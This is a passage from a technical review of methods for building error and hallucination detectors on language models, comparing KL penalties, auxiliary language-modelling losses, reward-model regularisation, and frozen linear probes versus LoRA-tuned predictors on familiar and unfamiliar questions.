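Raising the weight of the language-modelling loss to 0.5 restored the MMLU score and most of the win rate, but it moved the tuned model's probabilities slightly further from the original's. Obeso and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Another possible reason is that Llama-3.1-8B wrote only 10,000 of the roughly 25,000 training answers, and four other models wrote the rest. Next-token prediction on this mixture would train Llama to imitate the other models' writing as well as its own. The MMLU result also shows that a model can keep its knowledge while its word choices change.

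Even an average KL of only 0.0046 per token adds up to about 2.3 over a 500-token answer, so the tuned model's long answers will often differ from the original's. The penalty also applies only to the text it is computed on during training. If that text is all factual prose, the model's behaviour on code or other languages might still change, which is a reason to include varied replay text.

### Whose text the detectors read

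The sweep computes its AUROCs on answers that the original model wrote and the tuned network only read. In practice, a tuned copy also reads the original model's answers. But the auxiliary losses are meant to let one network write answers and detect errors in a single pass, in which case the tuned model writes the text. The sweep measures that model's win rate and MMLU accuracy, but not how well the detector finds errors in its answers.

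With a KL weight of 0.5, the AUROC on the tuned model's own text is probably not much lower, since the two models write so similarly. In another experiment, detectors trained on one model's answers also worked on other models' answers, typically losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. The AUROC is harder to predict for the model tuned without the KL loss, because that model's writing changed much more.

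Training a detector can also change which mistakes the model makes. Obeso and colleagues noticed that some answers became more cautious when they trained with the head on the final layer and a language-modelling weight of 0.01. When asked to solve an anagram, the original model confidently gave a wrong answer, while the tuned one replied that it couldn't solve it. These are only anecdotes, and the team didn't see this change with the head at its usual layer. If it were widespread, the remaining errors might be harder to detect than those in the test set.

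One experiment used detectors trained with a KL weight of 0.5 to monitor answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as the model wrote them. If any token scored above 0.5, the system stopped the model and declined to answer. For Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share of questions attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Wrong answers therefore fell from 55% of all questions to 9%, and right answers from 21% to 10%. The detector works during generation, but at this threshold it blocks more than half of the right answers. The experiment doesn't include a linear probe, so it can't show whether the adapter still outperforms one when used during generation.

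A developer could settle this by having the tuned model answer the test prompts and labelling the entities in its answers. The developer could then compare the LoRA detector's performance on those answers with that of a linear probe, fitted to the original model, on the original model's answers. The developer would also need to report how often each model hallucinates.

### Whether the loss improves the predictor

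None of the auxiliary losses in the sweep noticeably raised the AUROC. Earlier work did find that they helped the predictor, starting with Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K. Their verifier is a language model that reads a solution and estimates the probability that it is correct:

1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model, the generator, on the training problems for two passes.
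2. Have it write 100 solutions to each problem, and label each one by whether its final answer is right.
3. Train a separate verifier on these solutions for one pass.
4. For each test problem, generate 100 solutions and submit the one that the verifier scores highest.

The verifier's head has only two learned parameters, a scale and a shift, which it applies to the model's raw score for one reserved token. Training adds the squared error of the resulting prediction to the language-modelling loss, with equal weight. Verifiers trained on both losses picked correct solutions more often than those trained on the squared error alone. Cobbe and colleagues think that modelling the language of solutions better makes it easier to tell good solutions from bad ones.

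*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* used a separate generator with its own weights, so the verifier's language-modelling loss wasn't needed to preserve the generator's answers. The paper separated the two models to keep the generator from overfitting, but suggested that combining them should be possible. *Generative Verifiers* later brought the two objectives closer together by having the verifier give its verdict through next-token prediction and training it jointly to write solutions.

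The language-modelling loss may have helped for a reason unrelated to forgetting. It was applied to the training set's reference solutions, which are correct, so the verifier also learned what good solutions look like. Another result from the same paper suggests that overfitting was part of the problem. Verifiers that gave one score for the whole solution soon overfitted, while those that gave a score after every token kept improving. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, made the whole-solution verifiers perform about as well as the token-level ones.

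Kapoor and colleagues provide a test without this complication, because their penalty only compares the tuned model's probabilities with the original's. They call it a KL penalty, but it is actually the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = ½·KL(p‖m) + ½·KL(q‖m), where m = ½(p + q)

This divergence is about 0.007 for the earlier probabilities, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and it treats the two models symmetrically. Neither direction of the ordinary KL gave good enough results, so the researchers chose this symmetric version, which worked best, and applied it only to the answer tokens.

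Averaged over six models, the penalty lowered the ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 and raised the AUROC from 0.702 to 0.716. The improvement in calibration is large, but the gain in ranking is small and might not recur in another set of training runs. Overfitting is a likely cause of the poor calibration without the penalty. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 32 examples, or about 16 passes through 20,000 graded answers, which is enough for a model to become overconfident about examples it has memorised. Since the ranking hardly changed, rescaling the scores using a few graded answers to the test questions might have produced much of the calibration improvement.

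### Evidence from reward models

A reward model scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, and developers use it to train or select a language model's responses. It learns from pairs of answers, with a loss that falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the original next-token head alongside the new reward head, with both reading the same hidden states. They then trained with

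L = (1 − α)·L_reward + α·L_text

where α was 0.01 in the main experiments. In the simplest version, L_text falls as the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability.

They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning and with a frozen backbone, using a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the preferred answer higher. Unified-Feedback is the source of the training pairs, and the other two tests are unfamiliar:

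| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen backbone | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned with text loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned with text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
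| 400,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuned with text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, fine-tuning beat the frozen backbone by 3.9 points on familiar data but did 3.7 points worse on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the new head, which starts with random weights and can distort the backbone's features while it learns. With more data, fine-tuning beat the frozen backbone on every test. Adding the text loss improved on fine-tuning alone at every dataset size, and it helped most on HHH-Alignment, by 6.4 to 8.4 points.

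The method also worked well with bad labels. In a separate experiment, the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 25% of the training pairs, then used the reward models to choose among a language model's responses. The version with the text loss still chose good responses, while the others overfitted. Correctness labels contain mistakes too, so this robustness could matter for a correctness head.

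These results may explain why the auxiliary losses did not raise the AUROC in Obeso and colleagues' sweep. The sweep tested detectors only on LongFact, which resembles their training data. On familiar pairs, Yang and colleagues gained only 1.1 points from the text loss when they used the most training data. Repeating the sweep on the medical and maths questions would show whether the losses help more there.

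But the text loss trains the backbone on the preferred answers, so it adds information about preferences as well as preserving features. Cobbe and colleagues' verifiers were similarly trained on reference solutions. Kapoor and colleagues' penalty adds no such information, and it improved ranking by only 0.014. Some of the gains in the other two cases may therefore come from training on good answers. Running Yang and colleagues' method with a KL penalty in place of the text loss would show how much.

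### Why similar outputs can hide different states

A KL penalty keeps the next-token probabilities close to the original model's, but it doesn't do the same for the hidden states. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, h₁ and h₂. The next-token probabilities depend only on h₁, and a correctness head computes σ(2h₂). If training moves h₂ from 1 to −1 and leaves h₁ unchanged, the head's score falls from 0.88 to 0.12 while the KL stays at zero. Real output layers respond to almost every direction in the hidden state, but to some much more weakly than others. Later layers can also compensate for changes in an intermediate hidden state.

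A correctness loss relies on this freedom. To make correctness easier to read without changing the answers, training has to move the hidden states in ways that hardly affect the next token. Training with a KL weight of 0.5 appears to have done this. The resulting detector's head was linear, like the probe, and read the same layer, but its AUROC was 0.036 higher, and the model's outputs barely changed.

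The same freedom is a problem for any other head on that backbone. For example, a developer might have fitted a frozen probe to detect harmful requests before the correctness training. A low KL and an unchanged MMLU score would not show that the older probe still works.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning can change a model's outputs long before it changes the related hidden states. The researchers trained small transformers on an artificial language with several interchangeable rules for expanding each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of the rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output, but their hidden states continued to represent those rules as equivalent to the others for orders of magnitude more steps before changing.

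Halving the learning rate doubled the number of steps before the outputs changed but quadrupled the number before the hidden states did. This would be expected if a consistent gradient changes the outputs, while random noise in the updates slowly builds up and changes the hidden states. To check, Luo and colleagues altered the loss to ignore tokens once they became unlikely enough. The outputs then stopped changing, but the hidden states drifted on the same schedule as before. A model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English similarly lost its French output in fewer than 100 steps and its representation of French later.

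They did not test a KL penalty or a correctness head. But if noise alone can move the hidden states after the outputs have stopped changing, a penalty on the outputs would do little to prevent movement in directions that don't affect the outputs. An extra penalty on the squared distance between the current weights and the pretrained ones slowed the drift and sometimes prevented it. Ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, could make the drift happen sooner.

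Pulling the weights back towards their original values would also limit the changes that a correctness head needs, and how much accuracy the head would lose is unknown. A simpler precaution is to fit the correctness head last, as HARISSA does, and to refit or at least retest any older heads on the same backbone.

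## Whether the predictor holds up on unfamiliar questions

A KL penalty can protect a tuned model's answers, but the predictor may still work only on the kinds of questions it was trained on. Users will ask about other subjects and in other formats, so it matters whether the predictor loses less accuracy with a frozen or a tuned backbone. Theory and experiments from image classification suggest that freezing is better, but the few direct comparisons on language models mostly favour tuning.

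### How tuning can distort features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied pretrained image models with a new head. They compared training only the head with training all the weights, and explained the difference with a linear model:

f(x) = v·(Bx)

Here x is the input, the matrix B computes the features, and v is the head. With a squared error, one training example x with target y gives B the gradient 2(f(x) − y)·v·xᵀ. A step of size η therefore changes the features of any other input u by

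ΔB·u = −2η(f(x) − y)·v·(x·u)

If u is at right angles to every training input x, then x·u is always zero and training never changes the features of u. Training does change the features of the training inputs, and the head adapts to those changes, so it then predicts incorrectly from the unchanged features of u.

Suppose inputs have two entries, the right output is 15(x₁ + x₂), and the pretrained backbone computes a single feature, 4x₁ + 4x₂. Every training example has x₂ = 0, and the head v starts at 0. With the backbone frozen, v has to rise to 3.75, because 3.75 × 4 = 15. With both layers training, they share the work. For very small steps, gradient descent keeps v² − b₁² constant, where b₁ is the backbone's weight on x₁. Training therefore ends with v = 3 and b₁ = 5, while the weight on x₂ is still 4:

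| Input | Right output | Frozen backbone | Tuned backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), familiar | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| (0, 1), unfamiliar | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| (1, 1), partly familiar | 30 | 30 | 27 |

Large early gradients from a randomly initialised head can make the distortion worse, but the features become distorted even in the example, where the head starts at zero and takes tiny steps. Kumar and colleagues prove that, when the pretrained features are good enough, the tuned model's error on unfamiliar inputs stays above a certain level throughout training, so stopping early doesn't solve the problem. That level is higher when the starting head is further from the best one.

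Their remedy is to fit the head on the frozen backbone first and then tune both. In the example, tuning would start with v = 3.75 and no training error, so the backbone would receive no gradient. Real features are imperfect, so the fitted head would leave some error to correct, but much less than a random head would.

The argument depends on the pretrained features suiting familiar and unfamiliar inputs equally well. If the backbone's weights had started at 4 and 5, the frozen version would output 18.75 for (0, 1), while the tuned version would happen to output the correct 15.

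### Fitting the head first

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on ten changes of image data, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs, paintings and clip art. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| All weights tuned | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

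The frozen backbone beat ordinary tuning on eight of the ten unfamiliar test sets. The other two closely resemble the training data, and on one of them tuning led by almost ten points. Even when the researchers used the unfamiliar test data to decide when to stop training, tuning reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the frozen backbone.

Tuning changed the features of unfamiliar images more than the linear model predicts. On a set of animal photographs, it moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. Real unfamiliar images evidently have much in common with the training images, so tuning changes their features too. Fitting the head first cut both distances by a factor of nearly 20.

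Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, applied the remedy to RoBERTa, a small language model, on 13 text classification datasets. Fitting the head first again beat ordinary tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar text. They also found another reason it works. Fitting a head alone makes its weight vector w much longer, which lets later tuning change the scores while barely moving the hidden states. Raising the score w·h by 1 requires moving the hidden state h by only 1/‖w‖. On RTE, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the length of w grew from 0.78 to 31.

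The drawback of fitting the head first is overconfidence. With LoRA on RTE, it raised the expected calibration error from 0.119 to 0.181. Temperature scaling lowered the error of the two versions to 0.062 and 0.057, so a developer who used this method for a correctness head would need to rescale its scores. No model judged its own answers in these experiments.

### Tracking accuracy or consistency

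In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer examined what a tuned correctness predictor learns. They trained ten open models on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedMCQA) and computer-generated arithmetic. The academic and arithmetic questions came in four-option and ten-option versions, making five datasets.

For each dataset, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter and a linear head to predict the probability that the original model would give to the right option. The input contained the question and the options, but no answer. The test questions came from topics left out of the training set, such as philosophy and history for MMLU-Pro and ophthalmology for MedMCQA. The researchers chose topics on which the models were about as accurate as on the training topics.

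On the held-out topics, the trained scores had an average correlation of 0.73 with the models' accuracy. When the researchers asked the untrained models for their confidence in words, the correlation was 0.04. But a high correlation doesn't show what the head has learned to detect, so they also compared its scores with the model's consistency:

consistency = 1 − H/log M

M is the number of options, and H = −Σ p·log p is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives them. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts all of it on one option, even if that option is wrong.

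Suppose a model picks the same wrong option 95% of the time on one four-option question, and the right option 95% of the time on another. The remaining options share the other 5% equally:

| Question | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Usually wrong in the same way | 0.02 | 0.82 |

A head that tracks accuracy can easily tell these two questions apart, but one that tracks consistency scores both at 0.82, so any threshold that accepts the correct answer also accepts the wrong one. Asking the model again wouldn't help, because it would probably repeat its mistake.

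On the academic and medical questions, the trained scores correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medicine, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.81. The head gave high scores to many questions that the model almost always got wrong, and never scored a question below 0.25, the accuracy of guessing. On arithmetic, the same model's scores correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

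The arithmetic test was much closer to its training data, which left out multiplication by a one-digit number but included harder multiplication and easy addition and subtraction. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained predictors on academic and medical questions, these predictors also followed consistency more closely. The farther a test question was from the nearest training questions, the more its score tended to move away from accuracy and towards consistency, with a correlation of 0.49.

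The predictors also tracked consistency earlier in training. Over eight passes through the academic or medical data, they came to track accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the held-out topics. They had apparently memorised which questions the model got wrong. A developer who checked the scores only on training questions, or on close variants of them, would greatly overestimate how well the predictors work on new topics.

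A head on the last layer may simply pick up the answer probabilities, which the model computes from the same hidden states. To test this, the researchers retrained everything with the head halfway up the network. The average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. The predictors still tracked consistency on academic and medical questions, but their advantage in tracking accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared. The hidden states therefore contain information about consistency well before the output, while tracking accuracy seems to require the later layers.

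The study doesn't include a frozen probe for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the rise from 0.04 to 0.73 came from tuning the backbone rather than from the graded examples and the trained head. It also doesn't show that tuning makes a predictor fall back on consistency, because a frozen probe might do the same. For multiple-choice questions, a developer can compute consistency from the option probabilities without training, so a tuned predictor should have to beat this baseline on new topics.

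### Mistakes the model repeats

Frozen probes also have trouble with repeated mistakes. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They then trained and tested frozen probes separately on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied between samples, with equal numbers of each. The probes read the finished answer. These are average AUROCs for four models on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions:

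| Probe trained on | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |

When the dataset changed, AUROC fell by 0.06 on self-consistent errors and by 0.02 on varying ones. The frozen probes still scored 0.75 on self-consistent errors, far better than the 0.36 to 0.54 of semantic entropy, which relies on consistency alone by measuring how much the meaning varies between sampled answers. The probes therefore picked up something besides consistency, even on unfamiliar questions. This doesn't mean that they were better than the tuned predictors of Yax and colleagues, because the probes had the advantage of seeing the answer.

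Adding a second model helps more. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. When Tan and colleagues combined each probe with one on another model's hidden states, the average AUROC for self-consistent errors on the unfamiliar dataset rose from 0.75 to 0.83. Stronger models will probably need a second model too, because larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones.

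### Frozen and tuned predictors on new subjects

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, compared the two approaches directly. They split long answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct into separate claims and used Google searches to label each one. The frozen probe was a small neural network on the model's hidden states. The tuned version used LoRA to train the model to reply "True" or "False" to a claim. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on true and false claims:

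| Training data | Test data | Frozen probe | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | LongFact | 74.4% | 76.1% |
| Biographies | Biographies | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| LongFact | Biographies | 71.1% | 74.7% |

When tested on biographies, the frozen probe scored 5.9 points lower if it had been trained on LongFact instead of biographies, and LoRA scored 3.5 points lower. This put the frozen probe below the 72.3% that the untrained model achieved when asked directly. But the LongFact test had only a few hundred claims, so the 1.7-point gap between the two methods there is within the noise, and their 3.6-point gap on unfamiliar biographies is only moderate evidence. Balanced accuracy also depends on a threshold, which the team chose on validation data, so some of the frozen probe's drop could come from a threshold that didn't suit biographies.

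The detectors of Obeso and colleagues provide a test on two further subjects. LoRA had the higher AUROC on both, though only just for the larger model on maths. A developer may care more about how many errors a detector catches at an acceptable rate of false alarms. This table shows the share caught when the detector also flags 10% of correct items:

| Test | Llama 8B, linear | Llama 8B, LoRA | Llama 70B, linear | Llama 70B, LoRA |
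|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (familiar) | 58.8% | 68.0% | 64.5% | 72.3% |
| HealthBench (medical) | 58.4% | 68.0% | 64.8% | 71.2% |
| MATH | 57.4% | 69.1% | 68.8% | 64.8% |

LoRA kept nearly all of its advantage over the linear probe on medical answers, which contain the same kinds of names, dates and citations as the training data. Maths solutions have no such entities and differ more from the training data. On these, the smaller model's LoRA detector still did much better than the linear probe, but the larger model's did slightly worse.

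Tuning also did better when Kapoor and colleagues tested a new question format. But CoCal's head, which leaves the backbone unchanged, transferred from maths to factual questions better than training the model's own weights to estimate confidence.

### Why the results disagree

The argument from image classification depends on a frozen head working on unfamiliar data. This is plausible for images, because a sketch of a bear still looks like a bear, but correctness is less uniform across kinds of question. In *Unsure but Certain* (2026), a frozen probe fitted on GSM8K gave a statistically insignificant gain of only 0.021 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Refitting the probe on ARC-Challenge raised the gain to 0.105. If a frozen probe already works poorly on unfamiliar questions, tuning can do less harm to its performance there.

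Smaller changes do less harm to frozen probes. *Legible Failures* (2026) changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering information, one at a time. In all six models, a frozen probe still outperformed the model's own confidence after each change. When *ICR Probe* (2025) tested three hidden-state detectors on other datasets, their average AUROC fell by 9% to 12%. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes transferred reasonably well to new datasets in the same domain, but not consistently to other domains. Studies can disagree about unfamiliar questions simply because some use questions that differ more from the training data.

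How the head is initialized may also matter. Qin and colleagues had their tuned model reply "True" or "False", and the best predictor of Kapoor and colleagues also replied with ordinary tokens. Both reuse the model's trained output layer, so neither needs a new head with random weights, which is the main cause of damage in the theory. Obeso and colleagues did add a new head, and theirs is the comparison where LoRA's lead sometimes vanished. This fits the theory, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to show that the head explains the difference.

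Using LoRA instead of tuning all the weights is a less convincing explanation, because Tomihari and Sato prove that, in a simplified linear setting, LoRA changes the features in nearly the same way as full tuning, apart from a scale factor. The amount of training data could matter more. In the reward-model experiments described earlier, tuning without a text loss did worse than a frozen backbone on unfamiliar data only with the smallest training set.

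Some of tuning's advantage may also come from weak frozen baselines. Qin and colleagues used a multilayer network as their frozen probe, but Srey and colleagues found that more complex heads generally transferred worse than linear ones. The choice of features also matters. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports that many internal features predict correctness on familiar inputs, but very few still do on unfamiliar ones.

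*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) found that changing the programming language lowered an ordinary probe's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.67 for Qwen3-Coder. Two methods based on features that causally affect the model's output fell only to 0.73. But when comparing only items from the same programming problem, all the trained methods scored about 0.62, so the causal methods' advantage came from telling easier problems from harder ones. For a second model, gpt-oss, the AUROC of every trained method fell by 0.07 to 0.12.

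A fair test would compare three predictors trained on the same graded answers: a frozen linear probe, a LoRA predictor with a randomly initialized head, and a LoRA predictor whose head was fitted first. It would use progressively less familiar questions and report self-consistent errors separately. A developer with a particular use in mind can learn more from a small set of graded answers from that setting. In Srey and colleagues' experiments, 128 to 256 labelled examples were usually enough to train a useful frozen probe from scratch.
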